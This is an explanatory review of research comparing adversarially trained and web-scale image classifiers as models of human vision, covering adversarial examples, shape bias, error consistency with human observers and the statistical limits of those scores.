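# Whether scale and diverse data match adversarial training in producing human-like vision

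## What are the two routes to human-like vision?

An image classifier is a program that sorts photographs into a fixed set of categories, such as "pig" or "airliner". Almost all current classifiers are neural networks, which process an image through a chain of simple arithmetic steps. These steps use millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set by training on example images. Classifiers are usually trained and tested on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) reports that by 2021 networks routinely matched people, and often beat them, on photographs like those in their training set.

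A network can score well on a test without seeing as a person does. This matters to vision scientists, who want to use networks as models of human perception. It also matters to engineers, because a network that relies on different evidence from people will fail where people do not expect it to. Two ways of training networks to see more as people do have looked promising. Adversarial training uses images altered to make the network fail. The other method, which researchers usually call "scale", trains large networks on a very large and varied set of images, mostly from the web.

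### A change nobody notices

The problem with accuracy as evidence came to light in 2013, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues published *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest pixel change that would produce a chosen wrong answer. They found such a change for every image they tried, and the changes were very hard to see. In their best-known illustration, the network labels every altered photograph "ostrich". They named such images adversarial examples.

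The effect depends on how the change is designed, not just on its size. On handwritten digits, random noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits still left the network's accuracy at 51%, while far smaller changes designed for the network reduced it to zero. Many of the digits altered in this second way also fooled networks trained on an entirely separate set of images, so the effect is not limited to one network.

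In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attributed adversarial examples to "non-robust features" in image collections. These patterns predict the right label, but people cannot make them out and a tiny change can reverse them. On this account, a fooled network has learned something true about its data that no person would use.

### Training against the attack

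Ordinary training adjusts the parameters, written θ, to make the average loss small. The loss *L* is a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put a worst case inside that average:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

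Here *x* is an image, *y* its label, and δ a change to the pixels no larger than ε, the perturbation budget. The inner maximum is the attack, usually carried out by projected gradient descent. This method finds the direction in which each pixel should move to raise the loss, takes a small step that way, pulls the image back if it exceeds the budget, and repeats. The outer minimum is a normal training update, except that the network trains on the attacked image with its original label. Because each update changes the network, the next one needs a new attack. With three attack steps per update, a common choice for ImageNet, training takes roughly four times the computation of standard training.

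The attack is not mathematically guaranteed to find the worst change. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times from random points around the same image and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that gradient-based attacks rarely miss a much worse change. This evidence is experimental and should be treated with caution, because many published defences turned out to defeat only the attack they were originally tested against. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) therefore set up a public leaderboard that runs the same four attacks, together called AutoAttack, on every entry. A network that adversarial training has made resistant to such attacks is called a robust model.

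The budget's meaning depends on its norm, the rule for measuring the size of a change. The l-infinity norm caps the change to each colour value separately. A budget of 4/255, the leaderboard's standard for ImageNet, allows every value to move by up to 4 steps on a scale of 255. The l2 norm caps the Euclidean length of the whole change, so an attacker may concentrate the change in one small patch or spread it thinly. An l2 budget of 3, spread evenly over a colour image 224 pixels square, comes to about 2 steps per value. No exact conversion exists between the norms. In *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training*, Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper (2023) paired budgets that reduced clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) by about the same amount.

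The table follows their pairing. Its figures come from *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020), in which Salman, Ilyas and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 at many budgets. ResNet-50 is a widely used convolutional network, which slides the same small filters across the whole image. Without adversarial training, it reached 75.8% accuracy.

| l2 budget | Clean accuracy | l-infinity budget | Clean accuracy |
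|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.4% | 1/255 | 72.1% |
| 3 | 62.8% | 4/255 | 63.9% |
| 5 | 56.1% | 8/255 | 54.5% |

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images but greatly raises it under attack. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), an attack with an l2 budget of 3 cut an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 0.1%. The robust version started lower, at 57.9%, but kept 35.2% under the same attack. Newer robust models do better both on clean images and under attack. The strongest of the four robust models used in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) has 79.7% clean accuracy and 62.3% under AutoAttack at 4/255.

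The loss in accuracy has shrunk but not disappeared. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 30 robust ImageNet models with ordinary models of the same architecture and found that the robust models scored 8.5 points lower on average. Many of the ordinary models used the original training recipe rather than a later, improved one, so the real gap may be somewhat wider.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses a small proof to show why making a classifier robust to attack can lower its accuracy on clean data. The proof considers data with one strong feature that agrees with the label 95% of the time and many weak features that are each barely better than chance. The average of the weak features is right more than 99% of the time, so an ordinary classifier relies on them. But an attacker who can shift each weak feature by twice its average signal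 can make that average point to the wrong answer. Any classifier with 99% clean accuracy on these data therefore has at most 19% accuracy under attack, while a classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% with or without the attack.

More data does not help in this example, because the conflict between accuracy and robustness lies in the data distribution. If natural photographs contain the same conflict, no amount of ordinary training will make a network robust. One objection is that people seem to be both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle features that people ignore. Their example shows that the conflict can exist, but experiments are needed to determine how much it affects real images.

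### Why robustness was supposed to make features human-like

Adversarial training began as a security measure. Researchers thought it might also make vision more human-like because tiny pixel changes don't affect people. They reasoned that a network trained to be unaffected by these changes would have to stop using the features that only networks use, and that the features it used instead should be closer to the ones people use.

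Tsipras and colleagues supported the argument with pictures. For a given image, they plotted the loss gradient, a map of how strongly each pixel affects the network's error. The map looked like noise for ordinary networks but traced edges and other visible parts of the object for robust ones. They then attacked the networks with far larger changes to the image than those used in training. Images altered to fool ordinary networks looked like grainy originals, while those altered to fool robust networks looked like another category. This evidence is suggestive, but it rests on looking at examples, and they call the gradient experiments "only exploratory".

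Engstrom and colleagues generalised the observation by describing adversarial training as a "human prior" over features. A prior, in their sense, is a constraint on what a model can learn. Convolution, for example, builds in the assumption that an object stays the same when it moves across the picture. Adversarial training builds in an insensitivity to small changes that people share. To support their claim, they examined the network's representation, the list of numbers in its next-to-last layer. In an ordinary network, they could alter one photograph almost invisibly until its representation nearly matched that of a completely different photograph. In a robust model, they could match the representation only by making the image itself resemble the other one. Experiments with people have since tested such synthesised images more strictly.

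Salman and colleagues found a practical sign that the features had improved when they froze each network and trained only a simple classifier on top of it for new datasets. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, accuracy rose from 81.3% with ordinary features to 95.5% with robust ones, even though the robust models were worse at ImageNet. On photographs of pets, the gain was only 0.2 points. The gain was much larger on the CIFAR-10 pictures, which are only 32 pixels wide and have little fine detail to lose.

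Later work tied the meaningful gradients to robustness itself. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found them in networks made robust by a different method, randomised smoothing. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained networks directly to have such gradients, and the networks became more robust. However, *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) found that the gradients' alignment with human perception peaks at an intermediate level of robustness and then declines.

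The weak point in the argument is the step from "ignores what people ignore" to "uses what people use". People ignore tiny changes, but they also cope with rotation, odd lighting and crude drawings, which the formula above does not require. Two observers could both ignore every change within the budget and still disagree about where one category ends and the next begins. Reznik and colleagues similarly argue that when images designed on robust models also sway people, a partial overlap between model and person would be enough to produce the effect.

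### The route through scale

Scale did not start as an attempt to imitate people either. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced its main architecture, the vision transformer. The model cuts an image into square patches (196 for a 224-by-224-pixel image) and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. It can combine information from all the patches in its first layer, whereas a convolutional network starts by combining only nearby pixels. Because the design has fewer built-in assumptions, it has to learn more from data, and its strong results came from pretraining on large datasets.

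CLIP, the best-known image-text model, removed the need for hand-made labels. OpenAI's paper on it, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), used 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. During training CLIP receives a batch of *N* images and *N* texts, and has to work out which of the *N* × *N* possible pairings are real. One network turns images into lists of numbers, another does the same for texts, and training pulls real pairs together and pushes the others apart, as *Machine Learning for Brain Disorders* (2023) explains. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with a short text for each category. Used this way, with no training on ImageNet's labels, it held up much better than ImageNet-trained networks of equal accuracy when the kind of image changed, for example from photographs to sketches. (That is a different sort of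 robustness from resistance to attack.)

Training datasets have kept growing. Geirhos and colleagues tested models trained on datasets ranging from ImageNet's 1.28 million images to 940 million. Public collections later reached 5 billion image-text pairs and private ones 10 billion. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) built one of 100 billion in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*. Here, a web-scale model is one trained without adversarial training on hundreds of millions of images or more, mostly from the web.

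Training on large, varied web data can be expected to produce more human-like behaviour because it discourages networks from relying on shortcuts. These are cues that happen to work in both the training and the test photographs. Wrinkled grey skin, for example, may be enough to identify an elephant in ImageNet, but it doesn't help with a line drawing, and the web contains many drawings. Varied data discourage reliance on such cues even when nobody has identified them.

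Adversarial training guards against every possible very small change to each training image. Web data include much larger variations, but only the kinds found on the web.

### What "scale" bundles together

CLIP and a robust ResNet-50 differ in almost every way: the number of images, their diversity, the size and design of the network, the training objective, and the source of the labels. The benchmark that Geirhos and colleagues built to compare models with people has the same confounds. Its 52 models included five robust ones, all ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet. If a web-scale model beats those five, the reason may be better data than adversarial training can make up for, or simply a newer and bigger network.

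A few studies have tested some of the components separately. Wang and colleagues separated the number of distinct images from the amount of training by giving the same network either ten passes over 10 billion examples or one pass over 100 billion. The larger set made no significant difference on standard benchmarks. Their largest model's error on ImageNet fell from 25.6% to 24.9%. But a mid-sized model improved from 35.9% to 41.7% accuracy at identifying where in the world a photograph of household life came from. The extra images helped mainly with things that are rare on the web. They also found that filtering for quality, a routine step in building these datasets, removes some of that cultural variety.

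The objective is harder to isolate, because changing it usually changes the data too. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) describes a cleaner design, in which CLIP is trained on 2 billion captioned images and other networks are trained on the same images without text. Even a careful comparison can overlook other differences in training, such as augmentations, the random crops and colour changes applied to images. Geirhos and colleagues found that SimCLR, a method that learns without labels, handled noise and low contrast unusually well, but that ordinary supervised networks did just as well when trained with the same augmentations.

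Network size is not specific to either route. The robust models that Reznik and colleagues used have 45 million to 198 million parameters, and the two largest are also the most accurate, both on clean images and under attack, although their training recipes differ as well. Most studies compare large ordinary models with smaller robust ones, so "scale against adversarial training" is a loose description of the comparison.

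### What would count as a match

At its weakest, the claim that scale now matches adversarial training means that the two approaches score equally on one measure. But a single score can miss large differences. For example, Geirhos and colleagues note that two observers who are each right 95% of the time will agree on at least 90% of images even if they never make the same mistake.

Equality on every measure would be a much stronger result than equality on average, because improving on one measure may not mean improving on the others. Gavrikov and colleagues found that adversarial training made networks rely more on shape to judge objects, as people do, but made them worse at handling changes in contrast, rotation and noise. A web-scale model could therefore match an adversarially trained one on average and still score quite differently on individual measures.

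On the strictest reading of "match", both kinds of model have come to rely on the same features. Scores on natural photographs cannot establish this, because a network can agree with people on those photographs while relying on different features, which is why adversarial examples exist. Testing it requires images designed to make two observers disagree. Even if the two routes matched on any of these readings, that would not show how far both still are from human vision.

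## How is human-likeness measured, and how far can the scores be trusted?

To test whether a network makes the same mistakes as people, researchers need a record of people's answers for each image, because average accuracy does not show which images people got wrong. Geirhos and colleagues published such a record in 2021 as a benchmark called model-vs-human. Two scores calculated from it, shape bias and error consistency, have become common measures of human-likeness. Both are ratios that can mislead when a model is much better or much worse than people at recognising the images.

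### The model-vs-human benchmark

The benchmark contains 17 sets of altered images. Five sets each contain one kind of image: sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, photographs redone in the style of a painting, and cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. The other twelve distort photographs, for example with noise, blur, low contrast or rotation, mostly at several strengths. A total of 90 observers completed 85,120 trials. Four observers judged each distorted set, completing 1,120 or 1,280 trials each, and five to ten judged each of the other five sets.

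Observers saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patch of noise called a mask, and clicked on one of 16 everyday categories, such as chair, dog or airplane. The mask limits the feedback processing that follows the brain's first wave of signals. This makes the comparison fairer to networks that pass each image through their layers only once, but it also means the human scores reflect what people recognise at a glance. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that people might do better with more time.

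A network trained on ImageNet chooses among 1,000 categories, including many dog breeds, so the researchers convert its answers into everyday categories. For each everyday category, they average the probabilities that the network gives to all the matching ImageNet categories, and they count the category with the highest average as the network's answer. Random guessing would be right about 6% of the time. The final scores leave out the easiest level of each distortion and any level at which people averaged below 20% accuracy.

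Geirhos and colleagues chose to test a few people carefully rather than many volunteers online, so that they could control the screen, the viewing distance and the timing to the millisecond. But four people are too few to show how much people in general differ.

These images are out-of-distribution for a network trained on ImageNet, but less clearly so for a model trained on web-scale data. Geirhos and colleagues thought CLIP's training data was unlikely to include many of the exact distortions, but likely to include more greyscale and low-contrast pictures than ImageNet does. CLIP's accuracy on the greyscale and low-contrast sets may therefore be partly due to training on similar images.

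### Shape bias and the answers it leaves out

The best-known cue-conflict image shows a cat with the skin of an elephant. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 such pictures for *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, using style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. They started from 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures, and used only pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly before mixing.

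An answer to a cue-conflict image can match the shape, the texture or neither. To calculate shape bias, researchers discard the answers that match neither and take the share of shape answers among the rest:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}$$

People scored 95.9% and an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 22.1%.

Shape bias leaves out answers that match neither the shape nor the texture, and this can change which model looks more human-like. Suppose that, on 1,200 images, one model gives 300 shape answers, 100 texture answers and 800 others. Its shape bias is 300/400, or 75%. A second model gives 600 shape answers, 400 texture answers and 200 others, so its shape bias is 600/1,000, or 60%. The first model looks more human-like, although the second recognised twice as many shapes. A model can also raise its shape bias by getting worse at textures without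 getting better at shapes.

Real networks give many such "other" answers. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. When limited to a preselected set of categories, the networks named the shape in about 20% of cue-conflict images and the texture in about 30%. The other half of their answers named neither and were left out of the score. When the networks could choose from all 1,000 categories, the figures fell to 4% for shape and 21% for texture.

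Many of the images are hard for people too. When Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures, participants agreed fairly well about the shapes (0.73 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) but poorly about the textures (0.29). If people cannot make out a texture, choosing the shape is weak evidence that they prefer shape.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) identifies two further problems that could exaggerate the gap between people and networks. Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, which gives networks more evidence of texture than of shape. People answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's outline, which may have nudged them towards shape.

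Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the image into small squares and shuffled them, which destroys local shape. People kept 76% after the same shuffling. The network appears heavily dependent on local shape on this test, but texture-biased on the cue-conflict test. The two tests measure different things, because a network may follow texture when the cues disagree and still need shape when they agree.

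The choice of test also affects what adversarial training appears to do. Kim and colleagues built a replacement test from 6,000 pictures of clean shapes and clean textures, and scored each cue by how high the correct category ranked among all of a network's answers. Twelve adversarially trained ResNet-50s showed a large shift towards shape on the original images but no significant shift on the new ones. However, they judged their test partly by whether it gave the results they expected, and they had expected adversarial training to favour neither cue. Their result raises doubt about the shape bias of robust models but does not show that the bias comes from flaws in the original images.

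### Error consistency

Error consistency uses all 17 sets to compare two observers image by image, correcting for the agreement expected by chance. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) shows that raw agreement, the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, mostly reflects accuracy. Two accurate observers agree on most images even if their errors are unrelated. On the benchmark, Noisy Student, a network trained on 300 million images, had the highest raw agreement with people of all 52 models, at 76.4%. After correction for chance, it scored below an ordinary ResNet-50.

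Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, made the correction with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to compare two people's ratings. Let the observers' accuracies be *p*₁ and *p*₂. If their errors are unrelated, they are both right on a share *p*₁*p*₂ of the images and both wrong on a share (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂). Adding these gives the expected agreement:

$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

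Kappa is the observed agreement above this level, divided by the largest amount by which agreement could exceed it:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

A kappa of 1 means the observers fail on exactly the same images, 0 means they agree no more often than chance predicts, and a negative value means each tends to succeed where the other fails.

Suppose a person and a model classify the same 100 images. The person gets 80 right, the model gets 70 right, and they are both right on 62. The remaining counts follow:

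| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 62 | 18 | 80 |
| Person wrong | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 62 + 12 = 74 images, so the observed agreement is 0.74. The expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. Kappa is therefore (0.74 − 0.62)/(1 − 0.62) = 0.12/0.38, or about 0.32.

Any difference in accuracy lowers the highest possible kappa, so this pair could not have reached 1. Their agreement would be highest if the person also got all of the model's 70 correct images right. They would then both be right on 70 images and both wrong on 20, for an observed agreement of 0.90 and a kappa of 0.28/0.38, or about 0.74.

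*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) gives kappa a more intuitive reading by supposing that the model copies the person's result, right or wrong, on some share of the images and answers independently on the rest. Kappa equals the share copied if the two are equally accurate, and otherwise the relationship includes a correction for the difference in accuracy. In the example above, a kappa of 0.32 corresponds to copying 37.5% of the time. The correction also disappears when the person is right on exactly half the images, so kappa is easiest to interpret there.

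On the benchmark, researchers calculate kappa between the model and each person at each level of each distortion. They average over people, then over levels, and finally over the 17 sets.

Error consistency does not distinguish between wrong answers. If a person mistakes a bear for a dog and a model mistakes it for an airplane, the image counts as an agreement. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) therefore also measures how often two observers choose the same label when both are wrong. Shared errors are necessary for a shared strategy, but even identical answers would not prove that two observers work the same way. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two programs that sort a list by different steps and always produce the same result.

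### How large a difference is real?

Researchers long reported error consistency without a margin of error. Klein and colleagues estimated the margin by bootstrapping. They drew trials at random from the original data, allowing repeats, until they had a new sample of the same size, and then recalculated the score. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores forms a 95% confidence interval.

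The intervals for kappa are wide. In simulations with a true kappa of 0.5, they spanned about 0.2 even with 400 trials, which is roughly the gap between people and models on the benchmark. Each level of a distortion has between 160 and 640 images. The overall score is more stable because it averages over many levels, but the intervals of models next to each other in the ranking still overlapped.

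Small published gaps between models are therefore within the uncertainty of the scores. For example, Geirhos and colleagues (2021) report 0.240 for the robust ResNet-50 with an l2 budget of 5 and 0.237 for a network trained on 940 million images. This difference of 0.003 is too small to show which training method produces more human-like errors.

Larger patterns are more reliable. Klein and colleagues compared the original ranking with the rankings from their resampled data and found an average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.88, which means that about 94% of model pairs kept their order. Their analysis also confirmed that people agree with one another more than models agree with people.

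Checking whether two models' intervals overlap is a cautious way to compare them. All the models classify the same images and are compared with the same people's answers, so the two scores share part of their uncertainty. A direct test of the difference might therefore separate some models whose intervals overlap. But the method that Klein and colleagues describe resamples trials, not people, so it leaves out the uncertainty from having only four observers for most image sets.

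Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by how closely they resemble the brain, includes error consistency among its tests and has the same problem. Klein and colleagues did not have the models' individual answers, so they estimated the intervals with their copying model. A CLIP model came first, but any of the top ten could have been second.

For future experiments, they recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer, because small samples tend to underestimate the true kappa. They also recommend an accuracy of around 75%, and no more than 90%, because near-perfect accuracy leaves too few errors to compare.

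### The trade-off between accuracy and consistency

An observer who makes no errors always has a kappa of zero. If *p*₁ is 1, the two observers agree exactly where the second is right, so the observed agreement is *p*₂. The expected agreement is also *p*₂, so the difference is zero. A perfect model would therefore get the same error consistency as one whose errors are unrelated to people's.

The table shows how the limit falls, using the formulas above for a person who is right on 72% of images.

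| Model's accuracy | Highest possible kappa with this person |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.56 |
| 72% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.78 |
| 90% | 0.44 |
| 95% | 0.24 |
| 99% | 0.05 |

These limits apply to one person and one set of images, but on the benchmark a model must match several people who disagree with one another. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, calculated the best possible result for the whole benchmark. For each level of each distortion, they searched for the pattern of right and wrong answers that would agree best with the observers' answers. For a given number of right answers, the best pattern is broadly to be right on the images that most people got right and wrong on the others. They tried every possible number of right answers and combined the results across the benchmark.

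The resulting frontier is a curve showing the highest possible error consistency at each level of accuracy. It peaks at 0.674, when accuracy is 67%, and falls towards zero as accuracy nears 100%. The people average 72% accuracy, a shape bias of 0.96 and an error consistency of 0.43 with one another.

A model can agree with people more than they agree with one another, because people's errors include momentary lapses that nobody else shares. Suppose everyone misses the same 20 images out of 100, and each person also misses 10 others at random, which nobody else misses. Any two people then have a kappa of 0.52, while a model that misses only the 20 hard images has a kappa of 0.74 with each of them. *More Accurate, Less Human* reports kappas of 0.54 to 0.59 for the strongest models on silhouettes, which is above the average for pairs of people but within the range of individual observers. The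 human figure of 0.43 is therefore a useful reference point, but not an upper limit on a model's score.

The score is also an average over very different conditions. Xu and colleagues regrouped the benchmark's images by how much distortion lowered people's accuracy relative to unaltered images. Where people could only guess, they agreed with one another much less, so a model's low score on those images means little. The ranking of models also changed with difficulty. Image-text models were the most consistently close to people, but the order of convolutional networks and vision transformers reversed between moderate and severe distortions.

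In the example with lapses, the model is more accurate than any of the people, yet it agrees with them more than they agree with each other. A model can therefore be slightly more accurate than people and still score high. The limit becomes severe at around 90% accuracy. Above that, a low kappa can no longer show that a model's errors are unlike human ones, because the model makes so few errors.

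Most current scores are low for other reasons. The unmodified image-text model that Wolff and colleagues used as their baseline has an accuracy of 78% and an error consistency of 0.28, which they find is well below the frontier. But averages hide some large mismatches in accuracy. Klein and colleagues found that in many single conditions, the model's accuracy differed so much from the person's that only a very small kappa was possible. Pairs of people have more similar accuracies, so a higher kappa is possible for them.

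This affects comparisons between adversarial training and scale, because the two kinds of model are not equally close to human accuracy. In Geirhos and colleagues' results, people were right on 72% of the altered images and the robust models on only 50% to 55%. Of the four models trained on 300 million images or more, three scored between 68% and 71%, and Noisy Student scored 83%. Bringing a model's accuracy closer to people's can raise its error consistency without making it process images more as people do. For example, blurring the input raised the baseline model's consistency while lowering its accuracy to 72%, the same as people's.

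Wolff and colleagues argue that the formula is not the only cause of the trade-off. They reason that a model more accurate than people must use features that people do not, and so should behave differently. But a model could use the same features and have fewer lapses, or make better use of an image that people saw for only a fifth of a second. Error consistency cannot distinguish between these explanations once errors become rare. This limit does not apply to tests with no correct answer, such as odd-one-out accuracy, which compares judgments of similarity.

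## Which models make the same mistakes as people?

In Geirhos and colleagues' 2021 benchmark, the web-scale models recognised many more of the altered images than the robust models did, but the two groups had about the same error consistency with people.

### Both routes on one benchmark

The robust models in the table below are ResNet-50s that Salman and colleagues trained on ImageNet with increasing l2 budgets, starting from zero. The zero-budget model had ordinary training and serves as the control. The six BiT-M (Big Transfer) models are ResNets of different sizes trained on 14 million labelled photographs, which is more than ImageNet contains but far short of web scale. The two SWSL models learned from 940 million images through semi-weakly supervised learning.

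| Model | Training images | OOD accuracy | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50, standard release | 1.28 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, budget 0 | 1.28 million | 54.5% | 0.178 |
| Robust ResNet-50, budget 0.5 | 1.28 million | 55.1% | 0.203 |
| Robust ResNet-50, budget 1 | 1.28 million | 54.7% | 0.224 |
| Robust ResNet-50, budget 3 | 1.28 million | 53.0% | 0.239 |
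| Robust ResNet-50, budget 5 | 1.28 million | 50.1% | 0.240 |
| BiT-M (six models) | 14 million | 65.4–69.4% | 0.204–0.252 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| SWSL ResNet-50 | 940 million | 67.7% | 0.211 |
| SWSL ResNeXt-101 | 940 million | 69.8% | 0.237 |

The four robust models and the four web-scale models both average about 0.225 on error consistency with people, a fairly small improvement over the 0.19 average of the benchmark's 24 ordinary convolutional networks. People's error consistency with one another is 0.43, nearly twice that of either group. The two groups differ much more in accuracy, where the robust models average 53% and the web-scale models 73%.

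Error consistency (kappa) varies widely among the web-scale models. CLIP has the highest of all 52 models, and Noisy Student ranks 45th. Noisy Student is also the most accurate model, which limits how high its kappa can be, but this limit probably isn't the main reason for its low score. A model with 83% accuracy could still reach a kappa of about 0.69 with a person who is right on 72% of images. The limit may be much lower on some individual image sets.

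The benchmark's official ranking places the robust models lower than error consistency alone would. It combines a model's ranks on error consistency, raw agreement and the difference in accuracy from people, and a model with low accuracy does badly on the last two. The robust model with a budget of 3 is sixth on error consistency but 20th overall.

### The same network, trained in different ways

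Most of these models differ in design as well as training, but ResNet-50 appears in several versions, which allows a closer comparison. The robust ResNet-50 with a budget of 3, trained only on ImageNet, scores 0.239. The SWSL ResNet-50 scores 0.211, although it had more than 700 times as many training images. Its higher accuracy should also have helped, because at 67.7% it is close to people's 72% and could reach a kappa of about 0.90 with a typical person, while the robust model could reach only about 0.61.

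The gap of 0.028 in favor of adversarial training is small. The two ordinary ResNet-50s in the table differ by 0.030, even though they share an architecture and a training set, so details of the training recipe, or chance, can change the score by at least that much. Each score also has its own sampling error.

There is better evidence that adversarial training itself raises error consistency. In Salman and colleagues' series, the score rises at every step, from 0.178 without attacks to 0.240 at the largest attack budget. That gain of 0.062 is about twice the difference between the two ordinary ResNet-50s. Nearly all of it occurs by a budget of 3, after which accuracy keeps falling while error consistency barely rises. The effect of the SWSL ResNet-50's extra data is unclear because the benchmark has no matching control for it. It scores 0.033 higher than one ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.003 higher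 than the other.

A moderate amount of extra data did as well as adversarial training. The smallest BiT-M model, a modified ResNet-50, scores 0.240, the same as the most robust network, and its accuracy is 15 points higher. It also beats the SWSL ResNet-50, which was trained on 67 times as many images. A larger network doesn't seem to help, since the largest BiT-M model scores 0.233.

Extra data did not help vision transformers on this measure. Two transformers trained on 14 million images scored 0.209 and 0.206, while the ImageNet versions of the same designs scored 0.223 and 0.222, even though the models trained on more data were more accurate. However, the two pairs came from different software collections, so their training may have differed in other ways.

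### Where greater accuracy brings more human-like errors

The average over 17 image sets combines two patterns. On five of the sets (sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, cue-conflict images and blurred photographs), a model's accuracy predicts its error consistency almost perfectly, and models trained on more data score considerably higher on both. On the other twelve, which include noise, low contrast and rotation, the errors of more accurate models are no more human-like than those of less accurate ones.

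The improvement is clearest on sketches, where the best web-scale models agree with people almost as much as people agree with one another. Among the models trained on more data, Geirhos and colleagues found the first whose errors were more like people's than like those of standard networks.

People still do better than the models on the five sets, but the best models beat them on the twelve. Gavrikov and colleagues report that people are 87% accurate on edge drawings and 92% on sketches; an ordinary ResNet-50 gets 24% and 61%.

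Part of the split therefore follows from how kappa is calculated. With a person who is right on 87% of edge drawings, a model that is right on 24% can reach a kappa of at most 0.09, while one that is right on 60% can reach 0.36. This limit rises as models improve on the five sets, but on the twelve it falls as a model improves beyond people's accuracy.

This arithmetic cannot be the whole explanation, because it only sets an upper limit on kappa. A model can double its accuracy on sketches by recognising ones that people find hard, and its kappa will stay low. CLIP came close to the level of agreement between people, so it must have succeeded on largely the same sketches as they did.

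### How much does the amount of data explain?

Geirhos and colleagues used regression across their 52 models to estimate how much a score changes with data, architecture or training objective when the other two stay fixed. They gave each factor two values: ImageNet or a larger dataset, convolutional network or transformer, and supervised or self-supervised training (learning without labels).

A larger dataset had the clearest effect on error consistency (p = 0.00003). Transformers also did better than convolutional networks, though the evidence was weaker (p = 0.02). The training objective had no significant effect by itself, but the effect of data depended on it. Together, these factors accounted for about half of the variation between models. For out-of-distribution accuracy, the evidence for an effect of data was even stronger, and architecture mattered only in combination with dataset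 size.

These p-values make the regression look like stronger evidence about scale than it is. The regression classes datasets of 14 million and 940 million images alike as "large", so it cannot show whether increasing from one to the other helps. Half of the 12 models in the large group are BiT-M networks trained on the same data, so they are not really independent. All eight self-supervised networks were trained on ImageNet, so the interaction between data and objective probably depends on CLIP alone. The regression also has no factor for adversarial training, so the robust models count as ordinary networks with small datasets. Their fairly high scores would have made the benefit of more data look slightly smaller.

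Comparisons between the models are better evidence that data matters. On sketches, nearly all the networks trained on ImageNet fail on the same images, whether convolutional networks or transformers, supervised or self-supervised, ordinary or robust. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on similar data learn the same shortcuts.

They tested this idea by changing either the architecture or the data. On edge drawings, an ordinary ResNet-50 has a kappa of 0.68 with VGG-16, a convolutional network with a different architecture. Its kappa with another ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet images restyled to look like paintings, is only 0.10. So on these images, changing the data altered the errors far more than changing the architecture did. But on silhouettes, the two kappas are almost the same, at 0.71 and 0.67.

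If data largely determines which errors a network makes, that could help explain why adversarial training has only a modest effect, since it adds no new kinds of image.

### Why does CLIP score highest?

Geirhos and colleagues tried to find out whether CLIP's data, objective or architecture accounts for its score. The amount of data alone is unlikely to explain the score, since Noisy Student had nearly as many images and did poorly on error consistency. But the two models also differed in their labels, which came from a network for Noisy Student and from web text for CLIP.

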